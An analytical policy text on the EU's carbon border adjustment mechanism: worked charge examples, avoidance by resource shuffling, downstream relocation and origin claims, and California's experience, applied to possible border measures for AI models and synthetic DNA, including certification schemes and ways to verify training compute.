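Suppose an importer brought in 1,000 tonnes of hot-rolled coil in the first quarter of 2026 from a blast furnace mill that emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. The importer has verified emissions data, and the mill's government charges no carbon price. Assume that the correction factor K is 1 and that 1.370 is the right benchmark for the whole production process.

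The embedded emissions are 2,000 tonnes. The deduction is 0.975 × 1 × 1.370 × 1,000, or 1,335.75 tonnes, which leaves 664.25 tonnes to pay for. At €75.36, the bill is €50,058, or about €50 per tonne of steel. In 2034 there is no deduction, and the same shipment at the same certificate price would cost €150,720.

The table applies the same price and benchmark in other years and adds a cleaner mill that emits exactly the benchmark amount.

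| Year | Benchmark deducted | Bill for a mill emitting 2 tonnes | Bill for a mill emitting 1.37 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | €50,058 | €2,581 |
| 2027 | 95% | €52,639 | €5,162 |
| 2030 | 51.5% | €97,550 | €50,073 |
| 2033 | 14% | €136,266 | €88,789 |
| 2034 | 0% | €150,720 | €103,243 |

The 2.5% rate for 2026 applies to the benchmark, and the importer pays in full for all emissions above it. In this example, 630 of the 664.25 tonnes the importer pays for are above the benchmark, and an EU mill would also have to buy allowances for them. Applying the 2.5% to all of the importer's emissions would wrongly give only 50 tonnes, or €3,768.

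The cleaner mill's advantage is therefore €47,477 in every year. Among mills that use the same production method, those with lower emissions get the full reward from the start, and the phase-in raises the bill for all of them equally. Across production methods, the early bills reward low emissions less consistently. In 2026 the efficient blast furnace owes less than €3 per tonne of steel, while the much cleaner scrap-based mill owes €17. By 2034 the blast furnace owes €103 and the scrap-based mill owes €23.

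A carbon price abroad would lower the importer's bill by less than the headline rate implies if the mill doesn't pay that rate on all its emissions. Suppose the mill's government charges €20 per tonne but gives it free allowances for 80% of its emissions. The mill pays for 400 tonnes, or €8,000, and the importer's 2026 bill falls to about €42,000. Deducting the full €20 on all 2,000 tonnes would have lowered the bill by €40,000.

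The 2034 figure depends on the EU keeping to its schedule. Neder (2026) says in *EU ETS amendments*, an analysis for the advocacy group Sandbag, that the Commission's July 2026 proposals and a draft by the European Parliament's lead negotiator would both increase free allocation. If steelmakers received more free allocation, importers could expect a larger deduction too, because the rules forbid treating EU goods more favourably than imports.

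### The first results

By late 2026 no importer had bought a certificate, and the first annual declarations were not due for most of a year. The operating record therefore consists mainly of three quarterly certificate prices and the reports importers filed during the trial period from October 2023 to December 2025, when they had to declare emissions but paid nothing.

Those reports improved quickly. The European Commission's *Application of the Regulation on the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025) puts the share of importers that reported actual emissions at about 8% to 11% in the early quarters. By the third quarter of 2025 the share was 95% among those importing more than 50 tonnes a year. This shows that foreign producers can supply the data when their customers need it, but not that the data are accurate, since independent verification had not yet begun.

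Dünya reports that the EU imported 156 million tonnes of covered goods between 2023 and 2025. The largest shares came from Ukraine (21 million), Turkey (18 million) and Russia (16 million). Analysts can compare later volumes with these figures, but any measure of leakage also requires an estimate of what trade would have been without the charge.

The best early evidence of an effect on trade comes from Indian steel exports. In a study cited by the Commission, Vriz, Cojoianu, Fischer and Taschini found that firms near or below the EU's average emissions per tonne kept their sales steady and raised their prices by about 2% to 3%, while the prices of high-emission firms fell by about 9%. CBAM's designers intended a difference in this direction, and it appeared before anyone had paid the charge.

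The study covers one country and one industry, and it measures prices, not emissions. European buyers may now prefer cleaner Indian mills while the dirtier ones sell their steel elsewhere, in which case Indian emissions may not have fallen. The Commission also has an interest in presenting early signs of success.

### The gap for exports

CBAM protects EU producers only in their home market. As free allocation ends, an EU mill will pay the carbon price on every tonne it makes, including steel exported to countries where rival mills pay no carbon price. At the first-quarter 2026 price, a mill at the benchmark level would pay about €103 per exported tonne in 2034. Campolmi and colleagues find that most of the leakage in their model comes from EU firms losing export markets.

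*Export Carbon Leakage* (Montrone, Wehrl and Scholz, 2026), a study for the German Environment Agency, compares four remedies: rebates for verified carbon costs on exports, extra free allowances based on a plant's export share, a slower phase-out of free allowances in export-heavy sectors, and public money for cleaner plants. It concludes that none is clearly best. The rebates and both free-allowance options would work sooner but tend to weaken the incentive to cut emissions unless the government attaches conditions. Public money for cleaner plants keeps that incentive but costs more and takes longer to help.

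The remedies also differ in who benefits. A slower end to free allocation would help every firm in a sector, including those that export nothing. It would also shrink the charge on imports, because the deduction importers get is tied to free allocation. Extra allowances for plants in the EU ETS would not go directly to a machine maker that buys EU steel and exports the machines. Rebates are easier to aim at exporters, and basing them on a benchmark would avoid the weak incentive to cut emissions that comes with refunding each mill's own costs. But rebates are the remedy other governments are most likely to see as an export subsidy, a question that Montrone and colleagues leave aside.

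The Commission has proposed a Temporary Decarbonisation Fund, mainly for industries that export a lot. It would use a quarter of CBAM revenue in 2028 and 2029 to support production from 2026 and 2027, on condition that firms invest in cutting emissions.

### What the EU had to build first

The EU started with institutions that most border measures would lack. Two decades of emissions trading had given it a market price to copy, verified data on its own plants for calculating benchmarks, and a profession of accredited verifiers. Even so, the first certificates will go on sale more than five years after the Commission proposed the measure in July 2021.

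During that time, officials had to write a method for assigning emissions to products and estimate default values for each combination of product and country. They built a registry and connected it to customs records. Each member state needed an authority to approve importers, and foreign verifiers needed a way to become accredited. The Commission adopted eight sets of detailed rules on these and other matters in December 2025, less than a month before the charge began to apply.

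The EU also changed the law because of what it learned in the trial period. Importers' reports showed that a small number of them accounted for nearly all the emissions, so the EU added the 50-tonne exemption. Importers also struggled to find out what carbon prices foreign producers had paid, so the EU allowed the Commission to publish default prices instead. If the EU had charged from the first day, thousands of small importers would have faced bills they could not calculate.

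Some parts were still missing when the charge began. The rules on foreign carbon prices came only during 2026, and verifiers could not register until September, according to The Brussels Times' *EU prepares for stricter carbon checks on imports with new guidance*. Europalov's *EUs karbongrensejusteringsmekanisme* (2026), a Norwegian guide to EU law, reports that in July the Commission had to correct errors in the default value tables that made it impossible to calculate the free allocation deduction properly. The Commission did not begin looking for a contractor to build the platform for selling certificates until March 2026, when importers had already been accruing charges for two months.

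## Checking how a border measure is avoided

A border charge can make imports look cleaner without cutting anyone's emissions. An importer declares only the emissions of the covered goods it imports. The declaration leaves out what the same producer made for other markets and what went into products outside the scheme. If it uses a default value, it also leaves out how the producer actually made the goods. Firms can lower their bills by rearranging any of these.

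### Swapping destinations

Resource shuffling means sending the cleanest existing output to the regulated market and the rest elsewhere, with no cut in total emissions. Suppose a foreign steel firm owns two plants, each making 100,000 tonnes a year. The clean plant emits 0.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and the dirty plant emits 2. At first the dirty plant supplies the EU and the clean plant supplies the home market. The EU then charges €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide, with no deduction for free allowances. The firm can pay the charge, swap the markets the two plants supply, or rebuild the dirty plant to match the clean one.

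| Response | Emissions declared to the EU (tonnes) | Firm's total emissions (tonnes) | Border charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 200,000 | 250,000 | €16 million |
| Swap destinations | 50,000 | 250,000 | €4 million |
| Rebuild the dirty plant | 50,000 | 100,000 | €4 million |

The swap saves €12 million a year, so it is worth doing unless it adds more than €60 per tonne to the cost of delivering the 200,000 tonnes. It also weakens the protection against leakage, because a European mill as dirty as the firm's worse plant pays €160 per tonne of steel while the firm pays €40.

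Existing clean output limits the swap. If the clean plant made only 40,000 tonnes, the dirty one would still have to supply the other 60,000, and declared emissions would fall by 30% instead of 75%. The imports most exposed to the swap are therefore those from countries whose clean plants make more than the EU buys from them. Campolmi and colleagues note that most exporters own several plants, and cite evidence that Chinese firms with several plants shift emissions between them.

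Import declarations look the same whether a firm swaps which steel it sends to the EU or rebuilds its dirtier plant, so an analyst needs data on the firm's whole output. In the swap, the firm's average stays at 1.25 tonnes of emissions per tonne of steel, and the figure for its steel sold in other markets rises from 0.5 to 2. In the rebuild, the average falls to 0.5. A sign of shuffling is that the declared emissions per tonne of a country's exports to the EU fall while the average for its whole steel industry does not. Where firms publish no totals, national inventories or satellite observations may be good enough.

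### Moving one step down the chain

A charge on steel wire gives a foreign producer a reason to turn the wire into screws before shipping it. CBAM already covers screws, so the producer now has a reason to make products further down the supply chain, such as metal shelving.

A shelving unit that costs €100 to make might contain 50 kg of steel. If making the steel emitted 2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne, its carbon cost at €80 per tonne of CO2 is €8. A European factory pays this whether it buys European steel, whose price includes the cost of allowances, or imported steel, which carries the border charge. A foreign factory pays neither. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) calls this a "dual cost-push" and warns that it gives manufacturers a reason to relocate, so the border charge on steel is part of the incentive.

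Suppose European factories made shelving from imported steel, and foreign factories then take over production of a million units. Declared imports fall by 50,000 tonnes of steel and 100,000 tonnes of emissions, although the same foreign mill may still be making the steel. The EU appears to be importing less carbon, but the shelving production has moved abroad.

The sign of avoidance is that imports of covered steel fall while the amount of steel in imported uncovered products rises, especially from the same countries. Customs data give the weight of those products, but the analyst has to estimate how much of it is steel. If imports of wooden shelving rise as fast as imports of steel shelving, the cause is probably something other than the carbon charge, such as high European wages.

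The pressure to relocate is weaker later in the supply chain. A car with 900 kg of the same steel carries about €144 of carbon cost, less than 1% of a €25,000 production cost, and few carmakers would move a factory for that.

### Claiming a lower default value

CBAM's default values differ by country, so the charge can depend on the declared origin. Suppose the default for a steel product is 2.5 tonnes from country A and 1.5 tonnes from country B. At a carbon price of €80 per tonne, and ignoring the deduction for free allowances, the charge is €200 per tonne of steel from A and €120 from B. If A's steel counted as B's when its last processing step took place there, anyone who could arrange this for less than €80 per tonne would gain. Emissions would not fall, and the extra transport would add some. Campolmi and colleagues list rerouting through "clean" countries among the problems with average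 values.

An analyst can detect this by comparing a country's exports with what it could have made for export. If B makes 1 million tonnes of steel a year, uses 900,000 at home and sends 300,000 to the EU, at least 200,000 tonnes of foreign steel must have entered the country, unless it drew down its stocks. A jump in B's imports from A at about the same time would strengthen the suspicion. The steel that reaches the EU could still be B's own if B's builders are using A's steel instead. In that case the origin is genuine, and the two countries have changed which steel goes to which market.

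### California's imported electricity

Since 2013, California's carbon market has applied a border measure to electricity by requiring importers to hold allowances for the emissions of power stations outside the state. These stations supply about a third of the electricity Californians use. Power from different stations is identical, so shuffling requires little more than new contracts. Legal Planet's *UC Berkeley report demonstrates need for strict resource shuffling rules in cap-and-trade* (2013) illustrates shuffling with a utility that owns a solar plant and a coal plant in another state.

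The 45% leakage rate given earlier for California comes from a simulation by Caron, Rausch and Winchester (2015) with no rule on imported electricity. In a version where importers had to hold allowances and shuffling was banned, leakage fell to 9%, partly because the states that export power to California cut their own emissions. The 9% figure assumes that the ban works.

The ban was hard to write. Legal Planet's *The trouble with resource shuffling* (2012) quotes the state's first definition, which covered "any plan, scheme, or artifice" to get credit for emission cuts that had not occurred. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's hunger for low-carbon power could hurt other states*, federal energy commissioner Philip Moeller complained that the state had not clearly defined what it prohibited, yet made importers swear under penalty of perjury that they had complied. The regulator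 later exempted a broad range of activities from the ban. *Leakage in California's Carbon Market* (Cullenward, 2014) found that early trading was consistent with the leakage expected from those exemptions.

Importers could also avoid the measure by using a default value. California treats power from an "unspecified" source as if it came from natural gas. *California's carbon market is leaking*, an article in Grist, describes how a utility could replace a coal contract with unspecified power and report lower emissions while the coal plant kept running. If coal emits 1 tonne per megawatt-hour and gas emits 0.4, the switch would cut recorded emissions by 60%. A lawyer for out-of-state suppliers told San Francisco Public Press that the regulator had set the value for unspecified power too low, which could produce "phantom reductions".

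The evidence from California is mixed. Lo Prete, Tyagi and Hohl (2018) tested whether daily power flows into the state's grid responded to the allowance price, and their results support the leakage hypothesis. However, a significant response in power flows does not establish how many tonnes of emissions moved. The California Air Resources Board argues in its *Resource Shuffling FAQ* that no shuffling has occurred. It reports that two thirds of the coal capacity once under contract to California has closed, and that the rest is due to close or switch fuels.

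Plant closures are the right kind of evidence, because a closed plant can't sell its dirty power to anyone else. They are weaker evidence that the carbon market cut emissions, because cheap gas was closing coal plants at the same time. A plant could also have sold its power to other states for several years before it closed. Both the regulator and the suppliers who complained about its rules have a stake in the answer.

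### The EU's repair

The EU has tried to deal with all three kinds of avoidance in one revision of the CBAM law. The Council, which represents member states' governments, and the European Parliament each amended the Commission's proposal before negotiating a compromise. The summary of the earlier positions on shuffling comes mainly from Mondaq (2026), a legal news site.

| Stage | Date | Downstream products | Rule on resource shuffling |
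|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | 17 December 2025 | About 180 | A general rule against "abusive practices" by any actor |
| Council position | 12 June 2026 | About 380 | For high-risk goods and origins, importers must show that no harmful shuffling took place |
| Parliament position | 15 September 2026 | 457 | Country default values apply from the outset to high-risk goods and origins |
| Provisional deal | 1 December 2026 | 417 | Default values apply if importers can't show that they are not circumventing the rules |

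Silva (2026), in *EU widens CBAM to 417 downstream goods, retains safeguard clause*, reports that the Council wanted to add about 200 products to the Commission's list. Finland's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment (2026), in *EU:n hiilirajamekanismin laajentaminen eteni ECOFIN-neuvostossa*, also says that the Council wanted to double the coverage. Some summaries instead give 200 as the total on the Council's list.

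The Council defines resource shuffling as harmful only when a producer controls several sites with materially different emissions per tonne, purposefully sends the cleanest part of its output to the EU, has no structural plan to decarbonise the rest, and faces no carbon price comparable to the EU's. The firm in the two-plant example meets this definition. Two separate firms, one clean and one dirty, would not meet it if they swapped customers, although the effect on emissions would be the same. A firm with a convincing plan to decarbonise might also fall outside the definition before it had cut any emissions.

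Parliament's definition is broader and covers any reorganisation of production, sales or supply chains that redirects existing cleaner goods to the EU and dirtier ones elsewhere, without new low-carbon capacity or a net cut in the producer's emissions. This is close to the test in the table of the two plants, since it depends on the producer's total emissions rather than the shipment's. Parliament would identify high-risk goods and origins partly by comparing a country's low-carbon capacity with its exports.

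Both versions put some of the burden of proof on the importer, which is reasonable because the regulator can't see the foreign firm's other sales. The cost falls on honest producers who lack the documents. If the firm that rebuilt its dirty plant could not prove it, and the default value was 2 tonnes, it would pay €16 million instead of €4 million, the same as if it had changed nothing, so the rule would have removed its reason to rebuild.

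Relying on defaults to stop shuffling also means that firms gain more from getting a low default. The Council would treat moving the last substantial production step to another country as circumvention only if a lower default was the "sole purpose", and a firm can usually find a second reason. Tracing steel to the furnace where it was first melted and poured is a better safeguard. The deal strengthens this tracing, according to SteelOrbis' *EUROFER welcomes stronger CBAM rules but warns of insufficient downstream coverage*, though EUROFER, the European steel association, says much will depend on the detailed rules.

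The EU's deal to revise its carbon border adjustment mechanism covers downstream products if carbon accounts for at least 5% of their cost, imports supply at least 10% of the EU market, and making them causes at least 150,000 tonnes of emissions. EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) reports that the extension, which starts on 1 January 2028, would raise the annual value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion.

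A fixed list will become outdated as the carbon price changes. If making a tonne of steel emits 2 tonnes of CO2, a product meets the 5% test with about 31 kg of steel per €100 of cost at a carbon price of €80, but with only about 21 kg at €120. The deal provides for annual reviews, but between reviews analysts should look for rising imports of products just outside the list. EUROFER says hundreds of products containing steel remain uncovered, though its members would gain from a longer list.

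The deal also closes a gap for small parcels. From July 2028, sellers must surrender certificates for covered goods sold at a distance, including through online platforms, whatever their value. This is meant to stop sellers from splitting large deliveries into small ones, according to SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension*. But the deal also creates a lawful way to avoid the measure, since the Commission could temporarily exempt goods after severe and unforeseen harm to the EU market or a sustained rise in prices. Parliament had wanted to delete this clause.

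Both institutions still have to adopt the provisional agreement, and its full legal text was not yet public in early December 2026. The announcements use the Council's phrase, "harmful resource shuffling", but the agreed definition could differ from the Council's.

### Avoidance with AI models and DNA

A border measure for AI might admit only certified models. A developer could then certify one model for the adopting countries and build others outside the rules. If it uses 10^25 operations to train the certified model and 10^26 to train another that it sells elsewhere, every model it sells in the adopting countries is certified, but only 9% of its training compute went into the certified model.

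A developer could sell a certified model in the adopting countries and a riskier one elsewhere. This could be worse than steel shuffling, which leaves total emissions unchanged. Revenue from the certified model could help pay for the risky one, and the risks may spread beyond the countries where the risky model is sold. A widening gap between the best model the developer sells in the adopting countries and the best one it has anywhere is a sign of this, but a careful developer may also hold back its strongest model for more testing. To tell these cases apart, a regulator needs to know about the developer's whole operation, which is one argument for certifying developers as well as models.

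Just as a steel exporter can avoid a border measure by shipping shelving instead of steel, a foreign firm could use an uncertified model to write software or analyse documents and sell only the results. Spending on these foreign services would then rise while sales of foreign models stayed flat. This would be much harder to detect than the shift to shelving, because customs officers can weigh shelving, but trade statistics on software services do not record which model was used.

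Selling customers only finished work may reduce the danger if the control is meant to stop them from misusing a model. But if the control is meant to prevent harm from training the model at all, the service revenue helps fund the training that the adopting countries wanted to discourage.

A DNA supplier could screen only the orders bound for adopting countries. It would count as a supplier that screens, even though it would not check buyers elsewhere. In the earlier illustration, where a refusal stops half of dangerous buyers, a buyer has a 44% chance of success if 80% of suppliers screen. If a quarter of those suppliers do not screen that buyer's orders, effective coverage falls to 60% and the chance of success rises to 63%.

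Selective screening would show up as a difference between destinations in how often the supplier flags or refuses orders. Customers in different countries may order different things, so authorised test orders from matched customers would be better evidence than the raw rates. The supplier saves only a few dollars per order by skipping the check, far less than the €120 per tonne of exported steel that the two-plant firm saves by swapping destinations. If cost is the main reason for selective screening, suppliers should have little objection to a condition that certified suppliers screen every order, wherever it is going. A supplier that wants customers who avoid screening would object more strongly.

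If adopting countries accept another country's rules as equivalent to their own, claiming that country as the origin becomes valuable for AI and DNA too. Comparing the claims with production capacity still works for compute. A country with 5,000 chips that each sustain 10^15 operations per second needs about 231 days for a run of 10^26 operations. If developers report three such runs there in one year, at least one took place elsewhere.

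## Designing a border measure for AI models and synthetic DNA

To charge for carbon at its border, the EU had to decide which goods to cover, who pays, what they must measure, what figure to use when there are no measurements, and how much credit to give for a carbon price paid abroad. A government that wants a border measure for AI models or synthetic DNA must answer the same questions. Deciding what to cover is harder than it was for steel, because much of what matters never goes through customs.

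| What crosses the border | What a border authority can see | Who could answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | The shipment | Exporter and importer |
| Rented computing | Nothing, but the cloud company has billing records | Cloud company |
| Access to a model over the internet | Nothing, but there is a contract and usually a payment | Developer or its local representative |
| Downloadable model weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) | Nothing, and anyone can pass on a copy | Publisher, and companies that build products on the model |
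| Products and services made with AI | The product, but not the AI behind it | Importer |
| Synthetic DNA | The parcel, but not the sequence unless someone reads it | Supplier, buyer and carrier |
| Benchtop synthesisers | The machine | Manufacturer and importer |

CBAM charges the importer because the EU has no authority over the foreign steel mill. This works because a steel importer wants to stay in business and will pay to avoid a fine. A laboratory that imports DNA for ordinary research will comply for the same reason, but a fine for missing paperwork will not deter someone who imports DNA for an attack or uses a foreign AI model to commit a crime. For these buyers, the legal obligation has to fall on someone else with a business to protect, such as the supplier, the carrier or the cloud company.

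### A charge or a condition of entry

CBAM lets in any steel if the importer pays the charge. Suppose the developer in the earlier licensing example trains its $500 million model abroad and avoids the $10 million licence. The model earns $900 million, including $360 million from customers in the adopting countries. A charge of 2.8% on those customers' purchases would recover the whole $10 million.

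If the adopting countries copied CBAM, they would charge only for the share of the model that they import, which is 40%, or $4 million. The developer would still be $6 million better off than a domestic rival, which pays the full $10 million for its licence regardless of how many of its customers are at home. If two groups of countries each charged the full $10 million, the developer would pay twice, so the groups would need to credit each other's charges.

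Neither charge would make the model safer. A carbon charge can be set near the damage that a tonne of emissions does, so an importer who pays it has roughly covered the harm. The $10 million is only the price of the licence and does not reflect the harm the model could do. If the aim is safety, a condition of entry is a better measure, because it bars a model from sale unless its developer has met the safety duties.

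A condition of entry can be powerful even if the adopting countries are a small part of the market. In the earlier example of a ban on large runs, the firm made $340 million by training abroad and selling everywhere, and $250 million by training a smaller legal model at home. If the adopting countries also refuse to buy the large model, and they provide a share s of its $900 million in earnings, the firm does better at home when

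340 − 900·s < 250

This holds once s is above 10%. If a foreign government contributed $200 million to the run, s would have to be above 32%. These figures are illustrative, but an analyst could make the same calculation for each developer. The calculation is meaningless for a developer that does not plan to make money from the model.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to proposing a full border measure for AI. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries, not companies or models. To earn a certificate, a country would write minimum safety standards into its law and show that it can enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export AI inputs, such as specialised chips,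 to those countries.

Trager and colleagues sketch three kinds of licence as one way to meet the standards. Developers would need one for any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, such as 10^24 operations. They would also need one for the company itself, which would depend on its security and its record of compliance. Operators of data centres with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips would need the third kind. These operators could not serve unlicensed developers, and would have to account for the chips they bought and report customers who trained frontier models. At the chip speed used in the earlier examples, 1,000 chips finish 10^24 operations in under twelve days, so a data centre just over the chip threshold could soon reach the compute threshold. The compute figure is low by today's standards, since the EU's presumption of systemic risk starts at ten times as much.

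Certifying countries spares importers from measuring the compute behind each product. It also protects trade secrets, because each government inspects its own developers and the IAIO checks only whether the government does this properly. A country without the expertise to do this could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies. The scheme does not cover AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services.

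In a stronger version, a country must put the trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement usually harms the members that do it, so each prefers to leave it to the others. Here the restrictions apply by default, and a government that doesn't want to impose them has to change its law. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this version would be harder to launch and that if a major market left, others could follow. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in a shorter account, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, that a few major players could start the scheme.

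Existing regimes offer precedents for such a measure. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet the standards of the UN's aviation body, ICAO, and can bar the airlines of those that fall short. Ports can deny entry to ships from countries that fail key standards of the International Maritime Organization. The Financial Action Task Force lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, and the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022.

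These cases are good evidence that countries will change their rules to keep access to a market, but weaker evidence about safety. Trager and colleagues note that money laundering is hard to measure, and the fall in air accidents they cite, from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, also reflects better aircraft. Aviation also has an advantage over AI, because a plane has to land in the country that checks it.

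### Objections to certification

The widest part of the proposal is the import rule, which would apply to any AI used in developing a product. CBAM's extension to 417 downstream products uses numerical tests to leave out goods with little carbon, but the IAIO rule has no equivalent. Any of the many companies that supply a car's parts might have used an AI model to write software or design a component. If each of 100 suppliers had a 99% chance of being able to document where its AI was trained, the carmaker would have complete records only 37% of the time. Trager and colleagues point to certified timber, which inspectors trace from forest to shop, and to new standards for tracking digital files. But unlike timber, advice from a model leaves no physical trail. A workable version would start with AI models and services sold directly, then add products in which AI does much of the work.

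A country certificate also treats careful and careless developers alike. Under CBAM, a foreign steel mill can prove that its emissions are low even if the rest of its country's industry is dirty. A careful developer in an uncertified country would have no such option unless the scheme allowed inspections of individual companies. Trager and colleagues consider this but warn that it would be controversial and could make a country's certificate less valuable. The option still seems worth including, because it would give developers a reason to become safer while their governments decide whether to join.

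*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) raises the further objection that developers can conceal training and that no global authority can enforce an agreement. The IAIO scheme does not need a global authority, because each member enforces the rules through its own trade law. Concealment is a more serious problem, because a certificate is only as reliable as the evidence that a government has found the large training runs in its territory.

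Trade law may also limit the import rule, although Trager and colleagues think its exceptions for safety and national security would allow it. Tribunals at the World Trade Organization ask how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. A ban on every product from a country could fail on the last point if the importing government could test the foreign models itself. The exceptions usually concern the final product, and Trager and colleagues say only that they arguably extend to how it was made. The rule on AI used during product development depends on that extension.

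### How the EU reaches models trained abroad

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based or trained the model. Customs officers are not involved. Most providers outside the EU must first appoint a representative there, much as a foreign importer needs a customs representative under CBAM. Developers report their own training compute and must notify the European Commission when a model meets the threshold of 10^25 operations. The Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model and, since August 2026, can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

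The Commission's 2025 guidelines also cover models that enter the EU inside another company's product. If the developer has clearly excluded the EU from its distribution, that company counts as the model's provider. This is close to CBAM's rule that the importer pays. The Act also covers AI systems operated abroad if their output is used in the EU, so in principle it reaches some firms that sell only finished work. An authority would still have to find out which system produced the work.

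The Act's effect on the model itself is less clear than its reach. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument by Christoph that companies can split compliance by market for AI, which they could not do for data protection. The GDPR made firms rebuild the systems that handle data, and keeping a weaker set elsewhere made no sense, whereas an AI developer can sell one model everywhere and give full documentation only to European customers. Iradukunda had argued in 2025 that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for these models apply to the model itself, so signatories would find it cheaper to follow the code everywhere than to build separate versions.

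Requirements on AI developers probably differ in how much they affect copies of a model sold outside the adopting countries. A safety test done for Europe produces knowledge about the model that is sold everywhere, and better protection against theft of its weights also helps everyone. A filter that blocks dangerous requests, however, can easily be switched off for other markets. An analyst should therefore assess the effect of each requirement separately.

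The EU may go further on copyright. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) describes a European Parliament report that recommends barring models from the EU market if they break EU copyright rules, even if the developer trained them elsewhere. The report has no legal force, the Commission has not begun to draft such a law, and it is unclear whether WTO rules would permit one. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has a binding but narrower rule, which requires certain AI services to credit publishers, but only in what they show to users in the UK.

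### Checking training compute from outside

Under CBAM, an accredited verifier visits the foreign steel plant. Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to check the compute figures that developers report. The paper also rated 20 hardware-level methods of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI computing by how close they are to use.

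The methods that are ready now resemble a factory audit. Inspectors can visit a data centre, read a cloud company's billing records and compare both with the electricity meter. Suppose a developer declares a run of 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold, on a cluster of 10,000 chips that each sustain 10^15 operations per second. The run should take about 10 days and, if each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts including its share of cooling, consume about 3,750 megawatt-hours. If the meter shows 42,000 megawatt-hours over the audited period, that is enough for a run of 10^26 operations. The developer may say that the rest was used to serve customers, and the meter can't show whether this is true.

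Software that classifies workloads could help. It has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against developers who disguise their work, and it works less well when they split a run between cloud companies. A developer with its own data centre has no outside supplier to keep records, so Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that supply their own computing.

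A stronger check would require the developer to save copies of the model at intervals during training, with a record of the data used in between. An inspector could pick one interval, repeat the training and see whether it produced the next copy. This would show that the declared run took place as described. It would not reveal a second, undeclared run, so other researchers have proposed that chips keep their own logs and that inspectors sample the chips. Both ideas still need research.

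The most direct method is a tamper-resistant meter in each chip. Chips such as Nvidia's H100 already count operations, but the counters are meant for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop a tamper-resistant system and 4 more years to get enough of the new chips into use. If they started at the end of 2026, enough chips would be in use between 2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari warns that by then chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated enough for a few countries to require the meters.

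Checking where a chip is should be possible sooner, which matters if developers claim to have trained in an approved country. A server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. Ansari reports an estimate that a network of a few dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

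Even an accurate measure of training compute would sometimes understate a model's ability, because distillation can give a small model much of a larger one's ability for far less compute. A regulator could add the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's, just as CBAM adds the emissions from steel wire to those of the screws made from it. That might work when one company owns both models, but so much text on the internet now comes from AI that the same rule, applied strictly, would push almost every new model over the threshold.

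### What to assume, and when to give credit

When an importer has no verified data, CBAM applies a high default value. The equivalent for AI would be to assume that a model exceeds the compute threshold until its developer shows otherwise. The EU AI Act has a version of this: the Commission can designate a model as carrying systemic risk based on its capabilities or number of business users, whatever its reported compute. The default has to be at least as strict as the treatment a developer would receive after full disclosure. Otherwise the riskiest developers will report nothing, just as the dirtiest mills would use an average default instead of reporting their own emissions.

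An evaluator can test an AI model's capabilities directly, whereas nobody can tell from a steel coil how much carbon dioxide its production released. If foreign developers cannot prove how much compute they used, the importing country could require access for testing instead. The test would cover only the version on offer, and it would not assess the security of the laboratory that trained the model.

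CBAM gives credit for a foreign carbon price only to the extent that the producer paid it, after refunds and free allowances. The equivalent for AI would be to credit the requirements a government enforces, not those it has only announced. Trager and colleagues suggest assessing outcomes, as the Financial Action Task Force does with its 11 measures of effectiveness. An index in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) instead counts arrangements, such as an accreditation body's membership in an international mutual recognition scheme or a signed cooperation agreement on AI. These are easier to count, but a country could have all of them without ever testing a model.

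An importing country can give partial credit for foreign rules. If a foreign government requires developers to report incidents but not to test their models, the importing country could accept the reports and ask only for the tests. For DNA, if the foreign rule covered orders of 200 bases or more and the domestic rule started at 50, suppliers under the foreign rule would need extra checks only on orders of 50 to 199 bases.

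### Imported DNA

The American policy adopted in November 2026 puts the obligation on federally funded buyers, so it covers imports without a customs check. The Cotton–Klobuchar bill would put the obligation on sellers, including foreign ones. The two approaches complement each other, because an American fine would do little to deter a foreign supplier with no American office or assets, while an American laboratory could lose its grant.

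The effect of the EU's proposed Biotech Act on imports will depend on how the final text treats suppliers outside the EU that ship directly to European laboratories. If they need a representative in the EU, as AI providers do, national authorities will have someone to fine. Otherwise, laboratories should be liable for buying from suppliers that do not screen.

DNA is also the one input that an importing country can check for itself. A buyer who orders from an uncertified supplier could file the sequence and their identity with a domestic screening service, which would approve the order before customs released the parcel. Screening 200,000 such orders a year at the $2.50 estimated earlier would cost $500,000. Customs could also send 1% of the parcels to a laboratory to confirm that the DNA matched the filed sequence. At $50 a test, this would add $100,000, bringing the total to $3 per order.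 The number of orders and the test price are illustrative.

This would catch a supplier that screens badly and spare honest customers from a ban, but it would miss a buyer and supplier who agree to mislabel the tube, since customs officers open few parcels. Benchtop synthesisers are easier to control because they are bulky and come from few manufacturers. A customs authority could require proof that each machine blocks unscreened jobs.

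### Actors who do not need the market

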